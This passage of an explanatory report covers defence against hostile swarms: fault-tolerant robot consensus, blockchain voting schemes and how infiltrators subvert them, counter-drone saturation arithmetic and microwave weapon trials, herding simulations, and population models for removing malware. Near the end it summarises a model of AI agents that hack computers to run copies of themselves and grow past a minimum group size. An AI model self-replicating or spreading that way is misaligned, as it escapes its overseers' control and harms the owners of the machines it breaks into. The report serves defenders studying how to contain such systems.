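When every robot hears every other, this condition gives the same one-third bound. With nine hostile robots among 30, the remaining 21 form an 11-robust network, which is enough because the condition requires only a 10-robust one. With ten hostile robots, the remaining 20 form a 10-robust network, but the condition requires an 11-robust one.

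Few real swarms are so well connected, because radios have limited range. *Toward Resilient Monitoring and Control of Distributed Cyber Physical Systems* gives a rule for building larger robust networks. Designers start with five fully linked robots and link each new robot to four existing members. Robustness stays the same as the swarm grows, so even in a swarm of a thousand, each robot is guaranteed protection against only one hostile neighbour. A defender who gets two hostile robots next to the same honest one exceeds that guarantee. If all the robots could hear one another, the defender might need hundreds of hostile robots to do so.

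### Making false reports expensive

The filter limits the effect of false reports but does not identify the robots that send them. Strobel and colleagues designed a swarm in which robots that keep lying lose the ability to report. The robots maintain their own blockchain, a shared record like Bitcoin's, and run a smart contract, which is a program stored on the blockchain.

The robots had to estimate what share of a floor was white; the true figure was 25%. Each robot wandered about, sampled the floor once a second and sent in its own estimate with a deposit of 40 tokens. The contract compared each estimate with the swarm's current average, and if the two were too far apart, the robot lost its deposit. Robots with accepted estimates got their deposits back plus an equal share of what the others had lost. If the contract rejected three of 16 estimates, for example, the other 13 robots gained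 about nine tokens each. Every robot also received a basic income of 20 tokens at blocks 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. These payments soon became rare, so robots that kept sending false estimates ran out of tokens.

Strobel and colleagues tested this on 24 real robots, with up to nine of them always reporting 0%. With nine, the median error stayed below 2.2 percentage points, while a plain average would have been wrong by about nine points. Results were similar in simulations where the hostile robots randomly reported either 0% or 100%, or reported any random figure. With 120 simulated robots, 30 of them hostile, the median error stayed below three points.

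The blockchain's storage and bandwidth requirements were modest for small, cheap robots. In a simulated ten-hour run with 120 robots, it grew to 73.6 megabytes, and each robot used an average of 2.11 kilobytes per second, under 1% of its Wi-Fi capacity. The main limitation was speed, because new blocks appeared at least 15 seconds apart, too slowly for the robots to use the blockchain for quick manoeuvres. Hostile robots also slowed agreement even when they failed to change the result, which might be useful to a defender who only needs to delay the swarm.

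An attacker who controls more than half the robots, or 13 out of 24, can make the record untrustworthy. But the rule for rejecting estimates may fail with fewer hostile robots. *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO* (Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) gives the rule's limit as 10 percentage points from the current average, though Strobel's paper says 20. If nine of 24 robots report 0% and the rest report 25%, the first average is 15.6%, and a 10-point limit rejects the false reports and keeps the honest ones. With ten hostile robots, the average drops to 14.6%, and the limit rejects the honest reports too. Real estimates vary, so the change would be less abrupt, but nine hostile robots is close to the number at which the rule fails.

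An attacker needs fewer robots if their reports stay just inside the contract's limit, which every member can read. Zakir and colleagues programmed robots to report nine points below the current average each time. The contract accepted these reports, and the average moved towards zero.

A defender can also gather intelligence from the blockchain. Each robot stores the full record of messages, so one captured robot could reveal what all of them have reported, unless the designers encrypt the messages so that the captured robot can't decrypt them.

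### Voting members out

Strobel's swarm had a fixed membership. Zakir and colleagues let robots join while the swarm was running, which makes it easier to replace lost robots but also makes the swarm easier to infiltrate. Their robots vote on which members to expel, and two or three new robots automatically enter for each one expelled. A newcomer must submit a set number of valid estimates before it can vote.

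About every eight minutes, each robot listed as suspects any robots whose reports matched too closely or lay too far from the average. The contract expelled any robot that appeared on at least half of the submitted lists and received at least five votes. Because each robot ran its checks for suspects internally, hostile members could not read the rules, whereas they could in Strobel's contract.

Each simulation started with 12 robots and ran for an hour, with ten runs per setting. "Naive" attackers always reported 0%, and "smart" ones reported nine percentage points below the average. The table shows results for runs in which newcomers had to send ten estimates before voting.

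| Hostile robots at the start | Newcomers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 12 | Three per expulsion, each with a 50% chance of being hostile | With smart attackers, about a third of the swarm remained hostile, and the estimate stayed within five points |
| None | Two hostile robots at each of five set times, plus two per expulsion | The hostile share rose as high as 80%, then fell below 33% |
| None | Additions at the same set times, plus two per expulsion, each with a 50% chance of being hostile | The swarm nearly tripled, then shrank to about twice its original size, with almost no smart attackers left |

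The length of the probation period made a large difference. When newcomers could vote after a single estimate, hostile robots in the second experiment voted out the original members and at times made up the whole swarm. Even with the longer probation, the swarm sometimes expelled honest robots. The researchers added no hostile robots in the last 15 minutes, so the swarm recovered after the attack had ended. A defender who kept sending hostile robots might have got a different result.

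Zakir and colleagues repeated the second experiment with real robots, starting with eight and allowing no more than 24. The number of robots fell in much the same way as in the simulations, but the researchers ran each of the four settings only once.

These attackers began lying as soon as they arrived. An infiltrator could instead report honestly until it gained a vote. If all 12 original robots submit lists, 12 such infiltrators would make up half the voters and could start expelling the originals. Zakir and colleagues argue that a swarm could guard against this by judging each robot's full history, but in their experiments the robots looked only at recent reports.

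The swarm also had a weakness that a defender could exploit without infiltrating it. Only the 12 original robots could add blocks to the record, and the blockchain needs more than half of them to keep working. Disabling six of them would probably stop all further voting, even if the swarm had grown to 30. Although the system has no single point of failure, a defender could look for this small group of essential members.

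### What happens beyond the limit

The one-third bound describes the worst case. With nine hostile robots out of 30, agreement is certain whatever they do, as long as the swarm uses a suitable method and its messages get through. With ten, some pattern of lies could prevent agreement, but the hostile robots have to find it and carry it out together, so the honest ones may still agree. In Zakir's second experiment, hostile robots outnumbered honest ones by as much as four to one, and the swarm recovered because most of the hostile robots could not yet vote.

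The guarantee covers only swarms designed to provide it, so fewer than ten hostile robots can still be useful to a defender. In a swarm that uses plain averaging, one hostile robot can pull all the others to a false value.

Robots stay active even if they completely fail to agree. They may split into groups that head for different places, or each may carry on with its last instructions. How much the disagreement helps the defender depends on k, the number of robots the task needs. A swarm that has to surround a target may fail, but robots that each carry a weapon and a stored destination can still do harm separately.

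Laboratory swarms probably differ from hostile ones in other ways too. The researchers owned all the robots and programmed some to lie, whereas a defender would have to capture a robot or copy its keys, then get it accepted by a swarm whose designers may have expected this. The experiments were also slow. Strobel's robots communicated only within 10 centimetres, and Zakir's checked for suspects about every eight minutes, by which time a drone attack could be over. A fast hostile swarm might therefore do without voting and shared records, which would leave it less protected against false information but less dependent on agreement.

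## Stopping a drone swarm in the field

The drones that armies now use in large numbers do little of the voting and error-checking that roboticists have tested in laboratories. The number that arrive at once usually matters more to a defender than how well they coordinate.

### How much today's drones coordinate

Swarms traditionally have no central control, but Hepworth, Yaxley and colleagues (2022), in *Report on Applied Research Directions and Future Opportunities for Swarm Systems*, noted that some modern ones also use it. Central control is the norm among military drones. Most current "swarms" are groups of drones that one operator controls through shared software, according to *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, a 2026 commentary from the British defence institute RUSI. Armies have demonstrated such groups in live-fire trials but have not used them on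 any meaningful scale in Ukraine. A 2007 study predicted that one person could reliably control no more than five vehicles, but an operator today can control 100.

Onboard software can fly a drone, recognise objects through a camera and sometimes respond to a threat, for example by changing route or turning back when jammed. In 2025, Ukraine used 117 partially autonomous drones to strike Russian bombers in Operation Spiderweb. An operator still plans the attack and often steers small attack drones by live video. The video link can suddenly degrade after a few kilometres, so many operations need relays on the ground or in the air. Destroying a relay or the operator's station can stop drones that depend on it, but may do little against long-range drones that have already left with their routes loaded.

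Defenders can also look for flaws in software that the drones share. RUSI's *Swarming Software's Defence Industrial Implications* describes systems in which drones from several manufacturers connect to common control software. One flaw in that software could make all of the drones fail in the same way, but the defender would have to find it before the attack.

### The arithmetic of saturation

A saturation attack sends more units at once than the defence can engage in the time it has. Suppose 100 drones fly at 40 metres per second across a zone 2 kilometres deep, which takes them 50 seconds. Four launchers that each need 5 seconds per shot can fire 40 shots in that time. If each shot has an 80% chance of hitting, the launchers stop 32 drones on average and 68 get through.

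In general, the average number stopped is

$$\frac{p\,L\,D}{v\,t}$$

where p is the chance of a hit, L the number of launchers, D the depth of the zone, v the drones' speed and t the time per shot. The formula applies only while there are more drones than the launchers can stop.

| Change to the example | Shots | Drones stopped | Drones that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 32 | 68 |
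| Every shot hits | 40 | 40 | 60 |
| The drones fly twice as fast | 20 | 16 | 84 |
| The defender has twice as many launchers | 80 | 64 | 36 |
| The zone is twice as deep | 80 | 64 | 36 |

Better aim helps little because the defender runs out of time. Stopping all 100 drones would take at least 13 launchers, and even 13 would succeed only about 84% of the time. Once the defence is saturated, every additional drone gets through.

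A defence can also run out of ammunition. RUSI's commentary on swarms warns that dozens of drones attacking together could quickly empty Arena, a Russian system that protects tanks by shooting down incoming weapons.

The average cost of stopping one drone is the cost of a shot divided by the chance of a hit. Suppose, for illustration, that a missile costs £100,000, a drone costs £20,000, and 40 missiles destroy 32 drones. The defender spends £4 million, or £125,000 per interception, to destroy drones worth £640,000. That may still be worthwhile if each drone would have done £1 million of damage, but the attacker can afford to repeat the exchange for longer.

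A defender may run out of missiles before it runs out of money. Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung (2026), a German political foundation, reported that the United States used more than 1,000 Patriot interceptors in the Iran war. The US Congressional Budget Office estimated that the country had lost between half and two-thirds of its missile interceptors since June 2025, according to Defense Daily's *BAE Systems Unveils Prototype High Power Microwave System For Killing Drone Swarms*.

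### When the drones attack the launchers

The sum above assumes that the launchers are safe. Wayne Hughes, a US Navy officer who taught at the Naval Postgraduate School, built a salvo model for warships that fire missiles at one another, in which each side's losses weaken it in the next exchange. For drones attacking launchers, his equation becomes

$$\text{launchers lost} = \frac{A - b_3 B}{b_1}$$

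where A is the number of drones in a wave, B the number of launchers, b₃ the number of drones each launcher can stop, and b₁ the number of hits needed to disable a launcher. If the launchers can stop the whole wave, they suffer no losses.

In the example, each of the four launchers stops eight drones per wave. Suppose two hits disable a launcher and the attacker sends three waves of 36 drones, all aimed at the launchers. Four drones survive the first wave and disable two launchers. The other two launchers stop only 16 drones in the second wave, so 20 get through and disable them. No launchers remain to stop the third wave, so all 36 drones get through. The salvo model therefore predicts that 60 of the 108 drones get through, compared with 12 under the simple sum.

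Small changes have large effects in this model. A wave of 32 drones would disable no launchers on average, but a wave of 40 would disable all four. Hughes's full model also has a matching equation for the attacker's losses, so a defender can use it to estimate the gain from hitting launch sites. Extended versions account for how well each side finds its targets and how alert it is.

### What each countermeasure depends on

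| Countermeasure | What has to be true for it to work | Drones affected at once |
|---|---|---|
| Jamming radio | The drones need a radio link in flight | All in range that use the jammed band |
| Jamming satellite navigation | The drones have no other way to fix their position | All in range |
| Guns, missiles, lasers and interceptor drones | The defender can find and hit each drone | Usually one per shot |
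| High-power microwave and radio-frequency weapons | The drones' electronics are vulnerable | All in the beam |
| Decoys and dispersal | The attacker cannot tell which targets are real, or has to spread its drones | Any number |

Jamming can stop a whole group of drones without a shot if they depend on the jammed signal. Some small attack drones now trail a fibre-optic cable that carries the operator's commands, so they use no radio. Ukraine has responded with mobile barriers of rotating barbed wire that cut the cables. Tom's Hardware's *Defense firm's EMP 'Dragon' weapon fries 51 jam-proof drones simultaneously* describes other ways around jamming, including drones that relay signals to one another and a camera that watches a magnetic compass in case satellite navigation fails. A drone that recognises its target by camera may need no signal in the last part of its flight.

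Jamming also has drawbacks for the defender. Silveria, Marques de Araujo and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized UAV Swarms for Ground Target Protection in GPS- and Communication-Denied Environments*, note that jammers use a lot of power, are hard to move and tend to disrupt other devices.

Guns and interceptor drones work no matter how the operator controls the attacking drones, but they deal with one drone at a time, so an attacker can overwhelm them by sending many at once. Ukraine has come to rely heavily on interceptor drones. Russia now mass-produces the Shahed, a cheap Iranian-designed attack drone, and in May 2026 Ukraine's defence minister said that the interceptor drones' interception rate against Shaheds had doubled in four months, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Interceptor Drones Double Kill Rate as Shahed Attacks Rise 35%* (2026).

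Lasers save ammunition, but they still take time to disable each drone. Tom's Hardware mentions a portable Chinese laser that disables a drone in under four seconds at up to 1,600 feet, or about 490 metres. A drone flying at 40 metres per second covers that distance in about 12 seconds, so one laser might stop three or four drones before the rest reached it.

High-power microwave weapons send out a burst of radio energy strong enough to disrupt or damage a drone's circuits. One burst can hit every drone in the beam, which makes these weapons the most direct defence against saturation attacks. They can also work against fully autonomous drones and those guided by fibre-optic cable, because both still need electronics. Their range is short, though, and designers may be able to shield the circuits if they accept extra weight.

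Decoys waste the defender's shots. Anokhin (2026), in *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine*, counted 5,131 launches that month, 3,065 of them strike drones and the rest decoys. If 40 of the 100 drones in the example were decoys and the defender could not tell them from strike drones, the 32 interceptions would include about 19 strike drones, and about 41 others would get through. If the defender could recognise the decoys, only 28 strike drones would get through.

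Defenders can use decoys too. Suppose the 68 drones that got through in the original example attack an airfield with ten real aircraft and 40 dummies, each drone picks a target at random, and one hit destroys an aircraft. On average, between two and three of the real aircraft survive. Without the dummies, almost certainly none would. But if the drones could divide the targets among themselves, 68 would be enough to hit all 50, so decoys work much better against drones that do not coordinate. Dispersal, such as moving the aircraft to several airfields, makes the attacker split its drones or leave some targets alone. It also spreads the defender's launchers more thinly, because each airfield then needs its own.

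### Trials of microwave weapons

In April 2025, the UK Ministry of Defence announced that a radio-frequency weapon had brought down two swarms in a single engagement. Rozouvan, in *UK radio frequency directed energy weapon downs first UAV swarm in test*, reported that soldiers had defeated more than 100 drones with it. That count covers all the trials, although Army Technology described a single swarm of up to 100. The weapon has a range of one kilometre, so it would have 25 seconds to stop drones approaching at 40 metres per second.

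Unmanned Airspace's *British soldiers take down drone swarm with radio wave weapon* gives an estimated cost of 10p per shot if the weapon enters service, which can't include the price of the weapon. If a weapon cost £10 million and brought down 1,000 drones in its lifetime, its price would work out to £10,000 per drone.

The main American weapon is Leonidas, made by Epirus. Epirus (2025) announced that Leonidas had disabled 61 out of 61 drones at Camp Atterbury, Indiana. In December 2025, a smaller version disabled fibre-optic drones in a government-monitored test, according to *Epirus Demonstrates Successful HPM Effects Against Fiber-Optic FPV Drones* (James, 2026). UNITED24 Media (2026) reported that Epirus called this the first recorded success of its kind but had not published detailed performance figures. Six months later, at a demonstration in New Mexico, all 12 drones in a swarm fell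 when operators fired an Army prototype based on Leonidas, according to *The Pentagon is testing lasers and microwaves to stop drone swarms* (Scoles, 2026).

| Trial | Drones brought down | Conditions | Source of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Wales, announced April 2025 | Over 100 across all trials | Air defence range | UK Ministry of Defence |
| Camp Atterbury, August 2025 | 61 of 61, including 49 with one pulse | Invited audience, site limits on range | Manufacturer |
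| Fibre-optic test, December 2025 | Fibre-optic drones | Government observers | Manufacturer |
| White Sands, June 2026 | 12 of 12 | Demonstration during a visit by the US defence secretary | Press report |
| Aselsan's Ejderha | 51 at once | Company video | Manufacturer |

The Camp Atterbury result of 61 out of 61 is less conclusive than it looks, because the weapon fired in seven separate engagements and one of them accounted for 49 drones. A weapon that failed in one engagement out of ten would still have a 48% chance of succeeding seven times in a row. Epirus said it had arranged the event for in-person viewing and within the site's range limits.

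A single pulse can stop 49 drones only if all 49 are in the beam. An attacker who knew about the weapon could send them from several directions or at different times. Epirus tested an attack from two sides, but with only three drones on each side. It also showed that the beam could bring down one of two drones flying close together and leave the other unharmed, which would help a defender with friendly drones in the air.

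The US military has begun moving these weapons out of test ranges. Defense Daily reported that three early Leonidas prototypes were operating in the area of US Central Command, which covers the Middle East. *Pentagon names 4 directed-energy weapons for counter-drone program at US bases* (Scanlon, 2026) reported that in October 2026 the Pentagon chose three lasers and Leonidas for a trial at American bases. In a Pentagon statement reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *United States*, Brigadier General Matt Ross, who leads the programme, said there was "no silver bullet" and described the weapons as one layer of a defence.

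Identifying the target may be harder than hitting it. Scoles describes two incidents in Texas in early 2026. In the first, border officials fired a laser at an object that may have been a party balloon. The aviation regulator closed the airspace around El Paso's airport because the officials had not informed it. Two weeks later, the military shot down a drone that belonged to the border agency.

### Interception rates over Ukraine

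The largest body of evidence on mass drone attacks comes from Ukraine, where the armed forces publish regular counts. These are one side's wartime figures, and outsiders cannot fully check them.

Ukraine's reported interception rate rose from 80.2% in December 2025 to 89.9% in March 2026, according to Euromaidan Press' *As Russia breaks air attack record, Ukraine's interception rate climbs to 90%* (2026). Russia launched a record 6,462 one-way attack drones in March. On 23–24 March, Ukraine recorded 982 drones and missiles in 24 hours.

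Even a high interception rate lets many drones through. According to Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung (2026), Ukraine intercepted 89% of drones in April, but it missed 722 and Russia hit 595 targets. Raising the rate from 80% to 90% halves the number that get through.

The rate then fell to 86.6% in one summer month, even though Russia launched only 4,951 drones. Euromaidan Press' *Russia is firing more missiles and drones than Ukraine can stop* (2026) attributes part of the fall to jet-powered drones, which fly much faster than the propeller-driven Shahed. UA.News' *Defense forces shot down more than 4,800 Russian drones in October 2026* (2026) and *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones* give separate rates for the two kinds.

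| Period in 2026 | All drones counted | Propeller-driven | Jet-powered |
|---|---|---|---|
| October | 75% | 89% | 66% |
| 22–28 November | 83% | 91%, including decoys | 77.4% |

The defence did about as well against propeller-driven drones in autumn as in March. In October, about a third of the jet-powered drones got through, three times the share of the other drones. This fits the saturation formula, in which faster drones leave time for fewer shots, but it may also be because faster drones are harder to hit.

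The October rates cover only Shaheds, while the November ones include decoys, so part of the apparent improvement may come from this change in counting. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (2026) lists 7,143 Shaheds and decoys for October, while the General Staff lists 4,859 Shaheds. The two sources give similar counts of jet-powered drones, roughly 2,600 to 2,700, so decoys probably explain most of the gap. All these figures also combine drones that were shot down with drones that were jammed, so they can't show how well each method worked.

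An independent tally by Owl Insight (2026), *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia*, counted 6,421 drones launched at Ukraine in November and 5,284 downed, or 82%. It also lists more missiles shot down than launched, so its figures warrant some caution. Russia claimed to have destroyed 15,848 Ukrainian drones that month but does not publish how many Ukraine launched, so nobody can calculate an interception rate from its figures.

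Attacks of several hundred drones have not overwhelmed Ukraine the way 100 drones overwhelm the four launchers in the example, in large part because Ukraine's defences are deep. A drone flying 500 kilometres at 40 metres per second spends about three and a half hours over defended territory, where aircraft, guns, interceptor drones and jammers can all engage it. Poor planning may also have weakened the attacks. RUSI points to evidence that Russian salvos of hundreds of drones have been less efficient than smaller ones because Russia lacked software to plan them. Better software could make large salvos more efficient even if the drones themselves did not improve.

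### Steering a swarm by its own rules

If a swarm's drones avoid obstacles and defenders, the defenders can herd the swarm without shooting, as a sheepdog moves a flock. The best-known herding method for drones is StringNet, by Vishnu Chipade and Dimitra Panagou. The defending drones form a closed ring around the attackers, with each neighbouring pair acting as a barrier, and then move the ring away from the protected area.

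*Modeling Large-Scale Adversarial Swarm Engagements using Optimal Control* (Walton, Kaminer and colleagues, 2026) reviews how StringNet herding has developed. Later versions regroup the defenders when the attackers split up, work in three dimensions, and send defenders to intercept attackers that keep coming despite the risk. Researchers have flown StringNet with real quadcopters, so the basic movements are physically possible. But herding only works on attackers that avoid risk. A drone that flies straight along a stored route would not react to the ring, so the defenders would have to hit or physically block it.

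Walton and colleagues modelled much larger battles. In their simulation, attacker i has position xᵢ and velocity vᵢ, and accelerates according to

$$\dot v_i = \sum_{j \ne i} F(x_i,x_j) + \sum_{l} G(x_i,s_l) + K\frac{h-x_i}{\lVert h-x_i\rVert} - b\,v_i$$

F pushes the attackers apart when they are too close and pulls them back together when they drift apart. G pushes an attacker away from any defender, at position s_l, that comes within a set range. The third term pulls the attacker towards the target at h with constant strength K, and the last term slows it down. A program searches for the defenders' paths that give the target the best chance of survival. Both sides also shoot, and are more likely to destroy an opponent at close range.

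In one run, 25 defenders with longer-range and faster-firing weapons faced 100 attackers. When the defenders stayed in place, some attackers got past and destroyed the target. When the defenders followed the paths the program found, they herded and shot the attackers, and the target was much more likely to survive.

The paper's main finding is that earlier models made herding look too effective. Simulating every possible sequence of losses takes too long, so those models gave each defending drone a gradually falling probability of survival but kept its push on the attackers at full strength. A defender that was almost certainly dead could therefore still turn attackers away, which Walton and colleagues call "ghost herding". They compared that model with one that weakens a drone's influence as its chance of survival falls, and another that removes it once the chance drops below 50%. The table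 shows how many defenders each model required to protect the target from 50 attackers.

| How the model treats drones that are probably dead | Attackers' weapons reach 10% farther | Defenders' weapons reach 10% farther |
|---|---|---|
| They keep their full influence | 21 | 21 |
| Their influence fades | 52 | 37 |
| They drop out below 50% | 65 | 30 |

The faulty model gave the same answer regardless of which side had the better weapons. The team ran 200 simulations of each test case in which drones were destroyed at random. The two corrected models closely matched what happened to the target in these simulations, while the faulty one was far too optimistic. This was true in a battle between 2,066 attackers and 200 defenders as well as in smaller ones.

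All these battles were simulated, and the team warns against using the numbers to plan a real defence. The team also assumed that the defender knows the attackers' weapons and the rules they follow, including how strongly they avoid defenders. If real attackers avoided defenders less strongly, or not at all, paths that relied on herding them could fail badly.

### Working out the swarm's tactics

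A defender might learn some of these rules by watching the swarm move. Walton and colleagues describe work by Donald Peltier and others, who used attackers' positions and velocities in simulated battles to train a neural network to detect whether the attackers communicated and whether they used proportional navigation. In this common guidance method, a pursuer turns in proportion to how quickly the direction to its target is changing. The presence or absence of each feature gives four possible tactics.

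The network could identify the tactic from a short stretch of movement. Later work trained it to cope with measurement errors and with different numbers and movements of defenders, and also planned the defenders' flights to provoke responses that would reveal the tactic.

Knowing whether the attackers communicate could help a defender decide whether to try jamming their links. But the network could only classify attacks as one of the four tactics it was trained on, so it might misclassify an attacker using another tactic. The defender also needs time to observe. In the saturation example, watching for ten seconds before the first shot would use a fifth of the time available.

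### Defending with a swarm

Silveria and colleagues built a small defending swarm that needs neither radio nor satellite navigation, so jamming would not stop it. Its drones circle a moving ground vehicle. Each drone watches its two neighbours, slowing when it gets too close to the one ahead and speeding up when the one behind gets too close. This spaces the drones evenly round the circle, and if one is lost, the gaps between the others widen.

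When an intruder comes within detection range, the drones leave the vehicle and circle the intruder instead. If the intruder then enters a smaller zone around the vehicle, the drones close in and hit it.

The team tested this with three real quadcopters against one intruder and reported that the drones detected, encircled and intercepted it. The tests took place in a room where cameras tracked every drone and supplied the distances that on-board sensors would normally measure, with some random error added. The team assumed that each drone had an unobstructed view in all directions. The intruder moved at no more than 0.36 metres per second, a slow walking pace. At three defenders per intruder, stopping 100 drones at once would take 300 defenders, which would still have to work out which of them should chase which attacker without communicating.

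## Removing units faster than they are replaced, and knowing when none are left

Unlike drones, many hostile programs replace their own losses, because each working unit can infect or recruit others. A defender can remove thousands of units a week and still face a growing system. Ecologists and epidemiologists deal with the same problem in animals and diseases. They treat it as a population problem, in which the outcome depends on whether additions exceed losses.

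### Additions and losses

Suppose a system has 100,000 units, and each unit adds 0.2 units a day. A defender removes 90% of the units in one sweep and then stops. The remaining 10,000 grow back to 100,000 in ln(10)/0.2 days, or about 12 days. Removing 99% instead of 90% would delay full recovery by only another 12 days.

Continuous removal can shrink the population if the defender removes units faster than the system replaces them. If the system adds units at a rate of 20% a day and the defender removes them at 25%, the population halves about every 14 days. If the defender removes them at only 15%, the population doubles in the same time.

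| Removal rate per day | Average life of a unit | Units it adds in that time | What happens to the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 days | 2 | Doubles every 7 days |
| 15% | 6.7 days | 1.3 | Doubles every 14 days |
| 20% | 5 days | 1 | Stays about the same |
| 25% | 4 days | 0.8 | Halves every 14 days |
| 40% | 2.5 days | 0.5 | Halves every 3.5 days |

The third column gives what epidemiologists call the reproduction number. The population shrinks only if this number is below one. Even then, going from 100,000 units to one takes about 230 days at a removal rate of 25% a day, and about 58 days at 40%.

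These figures hold only if the defender can always remove the same share of the units, but many defenders can only remove a fixed number each day. If a team can clean 10,000 machines a day, its removals match the additions when there are 50,000 units. Starting from 55,000, the system grows to 100,000 in about 12 days. Starting from 45,000, the team removes every unit in about the same time. One large sweep can be very useful if it brings the population below the level the team can handle and the team keeps working afterwards.

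### The epidemic threshold

In 1991, Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White, two researchers at IBM, published a model of how computer viruses spread. *Threshold Conditions for Arbitrary Cascade Models on Arbitrary Networks* describes them as among the first to borrow from epidemiology for this purpose. In their model, every machine is either infected or vulnerable, and a machine that somebody cleans becomes vulnerable again. If i is the infected share of the machines, it changes at the rate

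$$\frac{di}{dt} = b\,i\,(1-i) - r\,i$$

Here r is the removal rate, and b is the number of machines that each infected machine would infect per day if all the others were clean. The factor 1 − i is needed because an attempt on an already infected machine causes no new infection.

The epidemic threshold is the point where b equals r. If b is smaller, the infection dies out. If b is larger, the infection grows until the infected share reaches 1 − r/b, where so few clean machines are left that additions only match losses.

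With a million vulnerable machines, an infection rate b of 0.2 and a removal rate r of 0.15, the infected share settles at 25%. The number of infected machines then stays at 250,000, even though the defender cleans 37,500 a day. The defender can end the infection by raising the removal rate above 20% a day or by fixing the flaw that lets the program in. Fixing it on more than a quarter of the machines lowers the effective value of b below 0.15, and the infection dies out with no increase in cleaning. For the same reason, vaccination can work without reaching everybody.

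Chance also matters when few units are left. At these rates, an infection that starts from a single machine has a 75% chance of dying out, even above the threshold. With ten separate survivors, the chance that all ten lines of infection die out is 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%. A defender may therefore get rid of the last handful of units by luck, but should not expect to get rid of dozens that way.

Kephart and White's simplest model assumed that every machine is equally likely to contact every other. That assumption suits a program such as Conficker, which scans random addresses. *Threshold Conditions* points to overwhelming evidence that real networks are not this uniform. In a network with hubs, an infection soon reaches the hubs and spreads from them, so it can persist at much lower infection rates.

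In the earlier example of a large network, units have four links on average, but 1% of them have 200. Later theory replaces the average number of links with the largest eigenvalue of the network's table of links, which gives hubs more weight. That eigenvalue is roughly 100 here, so the defender would need to remove units about 25 times as fast as a calculation using the average of four would give. Cleaning or protecting the hubs first would greatly reduce the required removal rate.

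### Populations that need a minimum size

In all these examples, one unit can in principle restart the whole system. But some animal populations can't recover from very low numbers, because the animals depend on one another to find mates, hunt or avoid predators. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect, after Warder Allee, who reported with Edith Bowen in 1932 that goldfish in a group survived longer in poisoned water than goldfish kept alone. When there is a strong Allee effect, a defender only has to reduce the population below the minimum it needs to recover, and the remaining members then decline.

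Crawley and Tanaka (2026) propose in *Ecology of AI Agents* that groups of AI agents might have a minimum size below which they die out. They model agents that break into computers and use them to run more agents. If each agent works alone, the model has no minimum size, and whether the group grows depends on whether an individual agent is capable enough. If the agents collaborate, a larger group is more likely to succeed, so a large group can grow while a small group of the same agents dies out.

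In the collaborative version, the agents make one joint attempt in each period of length τ. If it succeeds, the group adds a new agents for each existing one. A fraction m of the agents is lost in every period, for example because someone shuts them down or their computing budget runs out. The population N then changes as

$$\tau\frac{dN}{dt} = N\,[\,a\,p(N) - m\,]$$

where p(N) is the chance that the joint attempt succeeds. The group grows if p(N) is above m/a. For p(N), Crawley and Tanaka treat hacking as a search through a branching set of possible steps, and get

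$$p(N) = 1 - (1-p_0)\left(\frac{N}{N_0}\right)^{-g}$$

Here p₀ is the success rate that testers measured with N₀ agents, and g measures how much the agents gain from collaborating. Setting p(N) equal to m/a gives the minimum size:

$$N_{\text{min}} = N_0\left(\frac{1-p_0}{1-m/a}\right)^{1/g}$$

In a worked example, a laboratory tests up to 16 agents and finds a 10% success rate. The group needs 20% to grow, and g is 0.035, so each doubling of the group removes about 2.4% of the remaining failures. A group of 16 would shrink, so the tests look reassuring. But the minimum size for growth is 16 × (0.9/0.8)^(1/0.035), or about 463 agents, and a larger group would grow without limit.

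The result assumes that the mix of agents stays the same as the group grows, that a success adds agents in proportion to the group's size, and that computers to break into never run short. It also assumes that the group loses the same share of its agents whatever its size, although a large group might be easier to notice. Each extra step of search depth must solve the same fraction of the remaining cases and multiply the effort required. Finally, the agents must divide the work well enough that twice as many do twice as much. Crawley and Tanaka tried changing this last assumption.

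| How useful work grows with the number of agents | Group sizes that grow |
|---|---|
| In proportion | Above about 463 |
| More slowly, because agents duplicate some work | Above about 1,714 |
| Levels off, because of a bottleneck such as a shared channel | Above about 550 |
| Rises, then falls as agents get in each other's way | Between about 761 and 2,610 |

In the version with a bottleneck, no group of any size grows if the gain from collaboration is below about 0.026.

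Crawley and Tanaka call this a toy theory and do not claim that any existing group of agents is near such a threshold. Very little data is available to set its parameters. They fitted g to published results for 1, 4 and 16 agents on a test of exploiting known software flaws, and got values from 0.025 to 0.069 depending on how long the agents reasoned. Across that range, the minimum in the worked example falls from about 1,780 agents to about 88. The test also did not measure whether agents could add more agents.

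If the model is even roughly right, small changes in removal could make a large difference. Raising the loss rate in the example by a quarter increases the minimum size a group needs to sustain itself from 463 agents to about 2,900, and doubling the rate increases it to about 1.7 million. Cutting the coordination channel would also help. If 1,000 collaborating agents were split into ten groups of 100 that couldn't reach one another, every group would be too small to sustain itself. But a defender would be unwise to stop removing agents at the calculated minimum, because nobody has measured the actual minimum and a more capable AI model would lower it.

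### How quickly owners clean their machines

The best evidence on ordinary clean-up comes from Conficker, a program that started infecting Windows computers in November 2008. Microsoft had already released a fix for the flaw Conficker used, but about a third of computers still lacked it in January 2009. That winter, companies and researchers formed a working group to take over or block the domain names through which Conficker's units received orders. The operators soon lost control of most of the botnet and abandoned it.

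In *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015) used almost six years of sinkhole records to measure how quickly the Conficker botnet shrank in 62 countries. They counted IP addresses per hour to limit double counting as customers' addresses changed. Infections rose until about the end of 2010, then fell at a steady rate. The median decline was 37% a year, with about 23% in the slowest countries and over 50% in the fastest. Nearly a million machines were still infected when the records ended. At the median rate, a million infections would take about 30 years to fall to one.

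Several governments and industry groups had set up national centres to help internet providers warn customers and clean their machines. The study compared six countries that had such centres (Australia, Germany, Ireland, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands) with the other countries and found no visible effect on how quickly infections grew, how high they peaked or how quickly they fell. The test on the rate of decline gave a p-value of 0.54, so a difference at least this large would be common by chance. Six countries are too few to rule out a modest benefit, and the German organisers said that much of their country's response to Conficker came before their centre opened.

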